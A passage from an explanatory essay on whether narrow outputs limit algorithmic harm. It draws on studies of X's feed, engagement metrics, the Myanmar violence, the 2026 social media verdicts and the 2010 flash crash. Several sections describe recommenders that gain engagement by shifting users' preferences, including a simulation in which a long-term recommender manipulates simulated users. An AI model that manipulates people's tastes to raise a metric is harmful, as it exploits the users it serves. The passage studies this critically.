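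The formula also gives some support to Shah's view that recommenders do not plan. Each prediction concerns the reader's reaction to a single post, and X's model scores each candidate independently of the others. The formula does not work out a sequence of posts that would change a reader over several months. But Narayanan notes that platforms change their weights often. If engineers keep the changes that raise usage, the company as a whole can find strategies that the ranker does not search for. Some reactions also have lasting effects. A reader who follows a new account today will see its posts next month, and the 2026 weights reward a follow directly.

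### Switching the algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let users choose between the For You feed and a chronological feed, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. The survey firm YouGov recruited active X users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

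The study combines two experiments. The first compared staying on the algorithmic feed with switching it off, among the roughly three-quarters of participants who already used it. The second compared staying on the chronological feed with switching the algorithm on, among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the smaller group.

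| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Give priority to issues Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
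| Follow at least one conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel about one party and the other.

When a study tests five or more outcomes, one or two could look significant by chance. Gauthier and colleagues therefore combined all questions on policy and current events into a single index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

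The individual figures are less certain. The group was so small that a test would reliably detect only a true effect of at least nearly 7 points on a question such as the one about Trump. When a study can barely detect an effect, the statistically significant estimates tend to be too high. A reasonable guess for a typical question is an effect below 5 points.

The browser data help explain how a list of posts changed opinions. Several hundred participants installed an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. Posts from news organizations made up 11.3 percent of the algorithmic feed and 26.7 percent of the chronological one, while posts from political activists made up 27.3 percent and 21.5 percent, respectively. The average post had 13,212 likes in the algorithmic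 feed and 2,781 in the chronological one.

People who switched the algorithm on also became more likely to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that, at the end of the study, these people's chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. So turning the algorithm off would not remove all of its influence, because it had changed which accounts people followed.

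This is a plausible reason why switching the algorithm off changed so little. The result for the larger group is also fairly precise: the index moved by 0.017 standard deviations, and the reported P value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a reversal as large as the 0.12 change from switching on. However, the researchers did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey missed, such as a stronger wish for control, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the asymmetry.

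If the explanation is right, one of the outside checks described earlier is less effective for recommenders. In that check, people let a system pursue a proxy until they see things getting worse, then switch it off. Switching off a ranker stops new lists but doesn't undo the follows and opinions that the old lists produced.

### How much of the effect comes from ordering

The For You feed reorders posts and also adds posts from accounts the user does not follow, so the experiment tested selection and ordering together. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) came closer to testing order alone. It used a browser extension to move posts up or down within X's algorithmic feed if they expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. It found that this changed how people felt about the other party,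 which seven weeks of X's own algorithm did not measurably do.

The two results are compatible. Piccardi and colleagues chose which posts to move based on how the posts would likely affect partisan feeling, whereas X's ranker is optimized for engagement and changes opinions only as a by-product. The comparison suggests that a ranker optimized to change partisan feeling could change it more than X's ranker has. An experiment on an existing feed measures the harm from its current metric, which may be much less than the most harm its action space allows.

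It is unclear why X's feed favoured conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects may depend on the owner's preferences, but they also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favouring right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company. A commentator in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that no one had to program a slant, because a model trained on reactions learns that anger keeps people on the platform. The shift would then be a side effect of a flawed metric, as the Goodhart argument leads us to expect. If the company chose the slant, the shift would instead be a case of people using a ranker for their own ends. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but in either case the ranker could only output lists of posts.

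### The earlier result from Facebook and Instagram

Before this experiment, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had no political effect. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. These users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarization.

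The study tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off, so it doesn't show that feeds are politically harmless, though people often read it that way. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) points out that such experiments could not determine whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views before the experiments began. The same test on X also found no effect, so a researcher who had only the larger group of X users would have reached the same conclusion as the Meta study and missed what happened to people who switched the algorithm on.

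Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in a letter to *Science* called *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Meta had altered its feed algorithm during the study, which used that feed as the comparison. If the altered feed was milder than usual, that limits how far the result applies to other periods, but it does not mean that the measurements were wrong. The X experiment, run on a different platform and without the company's involvement, also found no effect from switching off the algorithmic feed.

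In other experiments, people leave a platform altogether. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation removes everything at once, including friends' posts, followed activists and the time spent on the site, so these experiments show that the platform as a whole can influence politics, but not how much of that influence comes from the ranker.

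### What people react to and what they say they want

Political opinions are an awkward measure of harm, because people disagree about which opinions are better. A more direct test of the metric is whether readers would choose the posts that score well. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The algorithm showed people more emotionally charged posts and more posts hostile to their political opponents, and readers said these posts made them feel worse about those opponents. Readers did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked.

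Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a more recent study, led by Stanford researchers, that surveyed 715 X users on a standard scale of 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism. The researchers then scored the posts in each user's For You and Following feeds on the same scale. The For You algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers think this happens because users tend to engage more with content they disagree with.

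This fits the invented example of the cyclist post, where a probable argument earns more points than a probable like. But a mismatch with someone's values is not necessarily a harm. One of the researchers told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that many people may want to see diverse views, although he had no data on this and the 19 values may not capture it. Some mismatch is also likely under any metric, because people choose the accounts in their Following feed, while the For You feed adds posts from strangers.

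X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed in response to the study that the algorithm had once favoured replies, but added, "This is no longer true." The published weights are not enough to check his claim, because a reply still has ten times the weight of a like, but part of that difference compensates for replies being rarer. Finding out whether replies dominate the scores would require the model's predictions for real users.

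Both groups studied ranking posts by what people say they want instead of how they react. Milli and colleagues found that this reduced angry and partisan posts but might show people more of what they already agreed with. The Stanford-led team built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values, and its first author, Ziv Epstein, warns of a similar risk. Both rankers still only order posts, so the improvement comes from changing the metric. At least some of the harm from feeds therefore results from the choice of metric and can be avoided without narrowing the action space further.

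### Small effects on many people

The measured effect of X's algorithm on any one person is small. After seven weeks, about 5 in 100 people gave a different answer to a question about current politics, and there was no detectable change in party affiliation.

The total across a population can still be large. If 10 million people like those in the smaller group switched the algorithm on, an effect of 5.5 percentage points would mean that 550,000 more of them would call the investigations into Trump unacceptable, with a confidence interval from 80,000 to just over a million. The figure would be smaller if the estimate is too high, and it can't be converted into votes, because the experiment found no change in partisanship. It also can't be extended to all X users, because most were already on the algorithmic feed and nobody measured how it affected them in their first weeks. Gauthier and colleagues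 add that irregular users would probably show weaker effects, and that the shift seemed to come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

Switching the algorithm on had no significant effect on wellbeing, which is closer to the loss that Vendrov and Nixon tried to estimate. But the reported figures are compatible with a drop in wellbeing of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the researchers could have missed a loss too small for users to notice. The result is evidence against a large harm to the average user over seven weeks, but we can infer little from it about the small harm to nearly everyone that Vendrov and Nixon assume in their calculation.

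Slow changes are also hard to detect. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that deep political identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift. A seven-week study cannot show whether an early change in opinions would lead to a change of party over the years or fade as the news changes.

The study was also too small to detect rare harms. If a feed led one user in 10,000 to commit violence, a platform with 100 million users would have 10,000 such cases. Among the roughly 600 participants who switched the algorithm on, the expected number would be 0.06. An average over a few thousand people can therefore look reassuring even when a few extreme cases account for most of the damage.

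An experiment that randomly assigns people to two feeds measures only the differences between the groups, so it also misses any harm they share, however large the sample. Everyone in the study uses the same platform and lives in the same country. If activists write angrier posts because the ranker shows such posts to more people, those posts also appear in chronological feeds, and their effects reach people in both groups. The experiment would miss this shared harm even if it were larger than everything it did measure.

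## Harm that passes from a ranked feed through users and creators

Any harm that a comparison of two feeds can miss must pass through people. Users who read a ranked feed can vote, bully a classmate or join a mob, and creators can change what they post. If the ranker's narrow outputs failed to keep harm bounded anywhere, it was probably in the harm that passed through these users and creators.

### Russell's claim about predictable users

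In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm designed to maximize clicks does best by changing its users, not just by showing them what they already like. It is easier to find posts that a predictable person will click on, and Russell thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm learns to push people towards the extremes. He says the consequences include the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO, though he grants that some humans helped. The systems he describes are simple and already in use, and he asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent one could do.

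An invented example shows how a ranker could gain clicks by changing a reader's tastes. A feed shows her one post per session. At first, she clicks on gardening posts 10 percent of the time and on posts about a political conspiracy 6 percent of the time. After 20 sessions of conspiracy posts, her tastes shift and she clicks on them 15 percent of the time. Over 100 sessions, gardening posts would bring 10 clicks on average. Conspiracy posts would bring 13.2, with 1.2 in the first 20 sessions and 12 in the other 80.

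A myopic ranker, meaning one that maximizes only the next click, never starts showing the conspiracy posts, because their initial click rate is 6 percent, compared with 10 percent for the alternative. A ranker that maximizes clicks over more than 36 sessions does start showing them. Over a shorter period, the clicks lost early outweigh those gained later.

The ranker would also have to detect how those 20 sessions affect her. The effect is small and delayed, and people click more or less from week to week for many other reasons. Showing people more of what they already like brings an easier, immediate gain.

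X's published ranker is closer to the myopic kind, since it predicts reactions to one post at a time. Other companies have tried to optimize for long-term engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2022) describes this as a growing trend, usually pursued through reinforcement learning, and cites work by YouTube and Meta.

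Russell's claim requires a change in what a person wants, but more clicks on a topic do not necessarily mean that such a change has happened. Someone who discovers a channel about sourdough may watch twenty of its videos because she has always liked baking and didn't know the channel existed.

### A simulation in which six options were enough

Carroll and colleagues tested the mechanism on simulated users. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and users get more from items close to it. At each step the recommender picks one of only six mixes of content, and the user chooses an item. The user's taste then shifts so that they would get more enjoyment from the content they expect to see. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. They also made users with certain tastes behave less randomly, so that a recommender would gain by leading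 people towards those tastes.

The researchers then compared a myopic recommender with one trained to maximize long-term engagement. They valued the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommender had picked content at random.

| Recommender | Value by tastes at the time | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes under random content |
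|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best on engagement, which measures the value of the items users chose by their tastes at the time. Judged by the tastes users started with, however, those items were worth roughly nothing. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly, so a ranker can change people without looking ahead.

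The researchers changed the objective of the recommender in the bottom row to reward all three values. It lost some engagement but kept users much closer to their original tastes. All three recommenders chose from the same six mixes, so the differences came from the objective and how far ahead the system looked. The very narrow action space did not prevent manipulation.

These results show that the mechanism is possible but don't establish that it is common. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which a long-term recommender would manipulate its users, and they acknowledged that not every real setting is like this. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence occurs in practice.

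Other models make different assumptions about people. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes two general approaches, borrowing a model of how opinions change or learning one from data. In one borrowed model, people move towards beliefs close to those they already hold. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their tastes from drifting. Simulated users who resist should drift less than those who adapt, but a simulation cannot show which kind real people resemble.

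### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

A feed may also come to hold people's attention through a change meant to reduce use. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent. The effects on engagement lasted several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

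Luo and colleagues think the ranker had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed those users any, it collected little data that could correct the mistake. The campaign supplied that data, and the ranker then recommended more videos of the same kind.

If Luo and colleagues are right, the ranker discovered people's tastes rather than changing them. It is hard to tell which happened by looking at behaviour, since a viewer who acquired a taste for celebrity videos during the campaign would click much like one who had it all along. They argue that several patterns in the data help to distinguish the two cases, including differences between users who had previously seen more of this content and those who had seen less.

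Their explanation weakens one inference behind Russell's claim, because rising engagement alone does not show that a feed has reshaped its users. But even if the users got videos they really liked, they also spent more time on the platform in the middle of the night, which the campaign was meant to prevent.

The X experiment came closer to showing a lasting change in people, through the accounts they followed, but it did not test whether the ranker gained clicks by changing them. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Russell's. Feeds can change what people see, follow and to some extent believe, but nobody has shown that a deployed ranker makes its users more extreme because extreme users are more predictable. Establishing the political consequences he describes would require much more evidence still.

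### Creators write the posts that the ranker cannot

Readers' tastes may change slowly, but people who post for a living can check their audience figures every day. A recommender that cannot write posts may still show one like the harmful post D in the earlier example if a person notices what gets clicks and writes it.

Facebook's internal documents describe a similar effect. In January 2018 the company changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. A like earned one point, a simple reshare five and a significant comment 30 (Hagey and Horwitz, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead.*, Wall Street Journal, 2021). In April 2019, two Facebook researchers described the effect on political parties in Poland. One party's social media team said it had shifted its posts from an estimated 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative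 because of the algorithm.

By that estimate, 30 more of every 100 posts were negative instead of positive, and the party's followers would have received those posts in a chronological feed too.

The figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that wants to attack its opponents has a motive to blame Facebook. There was also no similar party unaffected by the change for comparison. A Facebook spokesman told the newspaper that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. That responds to a broader charge, because a ranking change can still give parties a reason to worsen divisions that have older causes.

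Creators' responses also complicate the basic bound, because the posts available to rank depend partly on what the ranker has rewarded before. Creators try different posts, see which ones reach a large audience, and make more of those. Together, the ranker and the creators search through far more possibilities than the ranker could alone, even if no one intends the result.

This search is slower than a computer's. It is also narrower, because most creators would not call for a murder however many clicks it brought, and moderators remove some posts by those who would. Creators can also adapt to a better metric. If Facebook had rewarded posts that readers later called worthwhile, the Polish party would have had a reason to write more of them.

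### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that soldiers had carried out mass killings and rapes and had burned villages. About 725,000 people fled to Bangladesh, and the mission considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. It held the army chiefly responsible and called for the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and other senior generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide.

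The mission also criticized Facebook, which for most users in Myanmar was effectively the whole internet. It described the platform as a "useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread hate and said the company's response had been "slow and ineffective". It did not estimate how much violence the posts had caused, and it called for an independent and thorough examination of that question.

In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International argued that Meta substantially contributed to atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar because its algorithms promoted posts that incited hatred and violence against them. It attributed the atrocities themselves to Myanmar's security forces. Amnesty cited Meta's internal research from 2016, which found that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. That research looked at political groups in Germany, so it supports the claim that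 recommendations can spread extremism but doesn't measure their effect in Myanmar.

The effect of ranking is hard to separate from the effects of having the platform at all and of moderating it poorly. Military officers, nationalist monks and ordinary users wrote and shared hateful posts, and many of those posts would have circulated in a chronological feed too. Facebook also had very few moderators who could read Burmese. A chronological feed with equally poor moderation might have done nearly as much damage, or far less. Amnesty's claim about ranking is plausible, but nobody ran that comparison in 2017, so the size of the effect is unknown.

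Facebook removed Min Aung Hlaing's account in August 2018, a year after the operations began. That November it admitted that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform "to foment division and incite offline violence". Responding to Amnesty's report in 2022, Meta said it supported efforts to hold the military accountable and that advice from local groups and the UN mission guided its safety work in Myanmar. In these statements the company conceded a failure of moderation but did not accept Amnesty's account of the algorithm.

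The ranker could only output lists of posts, but if Amnesty is right, it still contributed to mass violence. Some of the people who read and wrote those posts were able to burn villages, and the limit on the ranker's outputs did not similarly limit what they could do.

### What two juries decided in March 2026

Two American juries reached verdicts against social media companies within a day of each other. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman, Kaley, said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11 and had developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the jury had to decide whether her compulsive use was a substantial factor in her problems and whether defective design had directly caused her distress. It did not have to decide whether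 the companies had created those problems.

The jury found against both companies. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent. The companies had argued that her difficulties had other causes. They cited medical records indicating abuse at home and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media use as a factor.

Her lawyers focused on infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. They avoided complaints about the posts themselves, because Section 230 of a 1996 federal law shields companies from liability for what their users post. None of these four features determines the order of posts. Infinite scroll and autoplay can still increase the total harm from a ranker, because they deliver the next post it ranked without the user asking, so each person receives more of the posts it selects.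 But the verdict concerns the design of a whole product and does not establish how much of the harm came from ranking.

The New Mexico case was about whether Meta had misled the public about safety and failed to protect children from sexual predators. The jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act. According to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*, the jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The state had asked for $2 billion.

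The ranking algorithm came up more directly in the second phase of that case, which a judge decided without a jury. In August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. He agreed with the state that Meta had created addictive algorithms and an environment that helped predators reach children, as KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports. He compared the harm to pollution from a factory. He wrote that the effects on children "do not stay contained by its platforms" and burden families, schools, hospitals and the police, as quoted in Mint's *Trouble mounts for Meta*.

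But Biedscheid also concluded that Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from ordering changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. He could still reduce teenagers' exposure to the ranked feed by limiting how many hours a month they spend on Facebook and Instagram, and by restricting notifications.

### Appeals and settlements

The verdicts are not final. Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in the Los Angeles case in July 2026, after the trial judge refused to order a new trial (AP, 2026). Meta has also said it will appeal the jury's verdict and the judge's ruling in New Mexico.

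No second jury in Los Angeles has decided the addiction claims. The next two teenagers with trial dates settled or dropped their cases. Snap then settled with two more after jury selection had begun (Novak Jones, 2026, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). The next test trials should begin in March 2027. A California appeals court has refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

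The largest settlement came in August 2026, two weeks into the federal trial of a case several states had brought against Meta. The company denied the allegations but agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Novak Jones later put the total at up to $18 billion. Meta also agreed to offer young users a feed without personalized ranking and to set a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can lift. The agreement still needed a judge's approval when the parties announced it.

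A separate case in New Mexico led to a still larger penalty against Meta, $25 billion, in October 2026. Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* explains that the penalty concerns what the company told users about privacy and content moderation on Facebook. It is not a finding about addictive design or harm from ranking.

### How much harm still counts as bounded

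Legal penalties are a poor guide to the size of the harm. New Mexico's $375 million came from multiplying the legal maximum per violation by the number of violations. The judge's award brings the total to $942 million, less than 2 percent of Meta's 2025 profit, which KRWG's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts at roughly $60 billion. Meta's ability to pay that sum doesn't show how badly the platforms affected the children who used them.

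The deaths in Myanmar give a better sense of scale, because even a minor contribution to an atrocity is a serious harm. If ranking accounted for 1 percent of 10,000 deaths, 100 people would have been killed partly because of the order in which a company displayed posts. The 1 percent is invented, and the true share could be close to zero or much higher.

In the dispute about AI, catastrophe usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The harm that researchers or courts have attributed to feeds has been bounded in the sense that it has stayed far below that scale, but it has not been small.

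The format of a ranker's output does not limit how much harm it can contribute to. A list of posts can contribute to anything its readers are able to do, and readers in an army or a government can do a great deal. The ranker does depend on their cooperation, however. It can make an angry campaign more rewarding or a rumour more widely known, but politicians still have to run the campaign and soldiers still have to follow orders. Some people will refuse, and others will leave the platform or take the company to court.

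This dependence on users and creators probably partly explains why feeds have caused damage but not the disaster that the Goodhart argument predicts. It is a weaker protection than an output that cannot hurt anyone, because it varies with the people who see the feed. The same ranking code could be fairly harmless in a country with many sources of news and a restrained army, and dangerous in a country with neither.

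## Trading algorithms: what placing orders can do

A ranked feed does harm through people, who may take months to react or refuse to react at all, whereas a trading program mostly trades with other programs, which react within a fraction of a second. Two American cases, from 2010 and 2012, show how much damage orders can do in under an hour. The effects of these orders are also easier to measure than a feed's, because exchanges record every trade.

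### How one order moves the price

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a certain amount of something. A limit order, such as "buy 100 shares at £10.00 or less", sets the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody will trade at that price, the order waits in the order book, the exchange's list of unfilled orders. A market order trades at whatever prices the waiting orders have set.

Suppose the order book for one company's shares contains these invented buy orders:

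| Buyer's price | Shares wanted |
|---|---|
| £10.00 | 100 |
| £9.99 | 200 |
| £9.95 | 300 |
| £9.50 | 500 |

A trader sends a market order to sell 500 shares. The order uses up the first two buy orders and 200 shares of the third, at an average price of about £9.98. The best price open to the next seller drops from £10.00 to £9.95. If the buyers at £9.99 and £9.95 had cancelled a moment earlier, the same order would have sold at an average of £9.60 and lowered the best price to £9.50, a drop ten times as large.

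Other traders see the new price, and some have left instructions that depend on it. A stop-loss order tells a broker to sell if the price falls to a set level. An investor with a stop-loss at £9.60 would keep her shares in the first case but sell them in the second. Her sale would push the price down further and might trigger somebody else's stop-loss.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated for nearly five months and published their final account as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog Can Turtles Fly reprinted its summary in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

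The trouble started with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Worries about Greek government debt had already made investors nervous. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

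It used a program that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the total trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts they had just bought, and the E-mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The same traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 percent |
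| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| about 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back to nearly its earlier price |

High-frequency traders are firms that use programs to buy and sell very quickly while trying to hold little at any moment. They were among the first to buy what the fund was selling, and they soon wanted to resell it. When they could not find enough long-term buyers, they sold to one another.

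This trading led the fund's program to sell faster. Suppose the fast traders buy 1,800 contracts and trade them among themselves ten times. That adds 18,000 contracts to the minute's volume, so the program tries to sell 1,620 more in the next minute, even though no new long-term buyer has arrived.

The program used volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. The two usually go together, but here volume rose while the buyers disappeared. The program followed a fixed rule based on volume, even though volume no longer indicated what its users assumed. This was not quite Goodhart's law, because the program was not trying to push volume up.

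In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech about the investigation, SEC adviser Berman (2010) reports that waiting buy orders for the E-mini fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 p.m. and about 1,000 when the price hit bottom. The orders closest to the current price had stayed steady for most of the day, so a trader who watched only those would have seen little sign of trouble.

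The same fund company had made a sale at least this large within the previous year. For that sale, it combined manual trading with several programs that used price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. In May 2010, it sold that many in about 20 minutes. The company could place the same kinds of orders both times, so its action space cannot explain the difference. The market was also much more fragile in May 2010, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the program's rule.

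### Fast traders who kept to their usual pattern

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before to test whether the high-frequency programs malfunctioned or changed strategy as prices fell. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading pattern and labelled 16 as high-frequency traders. These accounts traded most often while keeping their holdings small.

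To see how high-frequency traders normally responded to prices, Kirilenko and colleagues compared the change in these traders' holdings each second with price changes in that second and the 20 before it. They found no significant change in this pattern while the price was falling on 6 May. The pattern did change for a slower group of intermediaries, which they call market makers.

High-frequency traders usually traded just ahead of price changes. On the three ordinary days, they accounted for about 34 percent of the buying that filled waiting sell orders. Their share rose to about 58 percent for the last 100 contracts sold before the price rose. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, on ordinary days or during the crash. That limit protected them from large losses, but it meant they could not absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts.

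Finding no change makes it harder to blame the crash on a fault in the fast programs, though it does not prove that nothing changed. Kirilenko and colleagues also do not claim that these traders caused the price moves. An inspector who checked each program for unusual behaviour might have passed them all, even at 2:45. The harm came from ordinary strategies combining with a large sale and a shrinking order book, which is hard to foresee from any single program's list of possible actions.

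### The five-second pause

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, has a safeguard called Stop Logic for cascades, in which one stop order pushes the price down and triggers the next. If a cascade would move the E-mini more than 6 index points, or about 0.6 percent at that day's prices, the exchange stops matching orders for five seconds. Traders can still add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and trading then restarts with an auction.

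When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. CME Group, which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing orders. CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and nobody can test what would have happened without it. But the regulators' staff also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause.

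The fund's program kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the remaining 40,000 in roughly six minutes, while prices rose rapidly. It sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall. The same rule did much less visible damage once buyers had come back, so its effect depended heavily on what other traders were doing.

### Shares that sold for a penny

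Individual shares did not immediately recover with the E-mini. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had also set their programs to pause when prices moved too far. These pauses began at different times, and each firm then had to decide whether to resume trading. Some suspected that their price data were wrong, and others feared a disaster they had not yet heard about. A significant number withdrew completely.

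This left some shares with almost no real buyers. Market orders to sell then reached stub quotes, absurd prices that some firms post only because exchange rules require them to quote something. Some shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in the United States, was at one point down 36 percent for the day. Berman points out that when its shares were down 23 percent, buyers across the whole market had failed to come up with about $25 million to buy them.

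Each firm's pause sensibly limited its own risk, but together the pauses removed the buyers that everyone relied on. An outside check can therefore increase total harm if it stops some participants and not others. The exchange's five-second pause, by contrast, stopped all E-mini traders at the same time.

Most trades were much less extreme. About 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98 percent of them within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. By about 3:00, most shares had returned to normal prices.

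### Who lost money in the flash crash

Most of the losses fell on people who sold at the lowest prices, including small investors whose stop-loss orders had triggered sales. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel every trade made at a price at least 60 percent away from the stock or fund's price at 2:40. This canceled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds.

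FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many other trades at very low prices stood. An investor whose $10,000 of shares sold for $3,900 got them back, but one whose shares sold for $5,000 did not. Whoever bought those shares gained when the price recovered, so much of the loss was a transfer between traders. The investor still lost half her money, but the losses overstate the damage to the economy as a whole.

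The pause and the cancellations limited the damage, and so did the lack of bad news about the companies. Once traders had checked that their data were correct, they had good reason to buy shares at half price. A fall that reflected real losses would not have reversed like this, even with a pause.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group objected to the attention given to the fund's sale. It said the fund made less than 5 percent of all E-mini sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, and that more than half of its selling came during the recovery.

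Both figures fit the regulators' account. The program aimed at 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, so its share of current volume would fall below 9 percent whenever volume was rising quickly. If volume doubled every minute, its share would be 4.5 percent. A small share of sales could still have a large effect. Berman argues that the sale mattered because it changed what other traders did, and that this effect took several minutes to spread. The evidence does not show whether prices would have crashed that afternoon without the fund's order.

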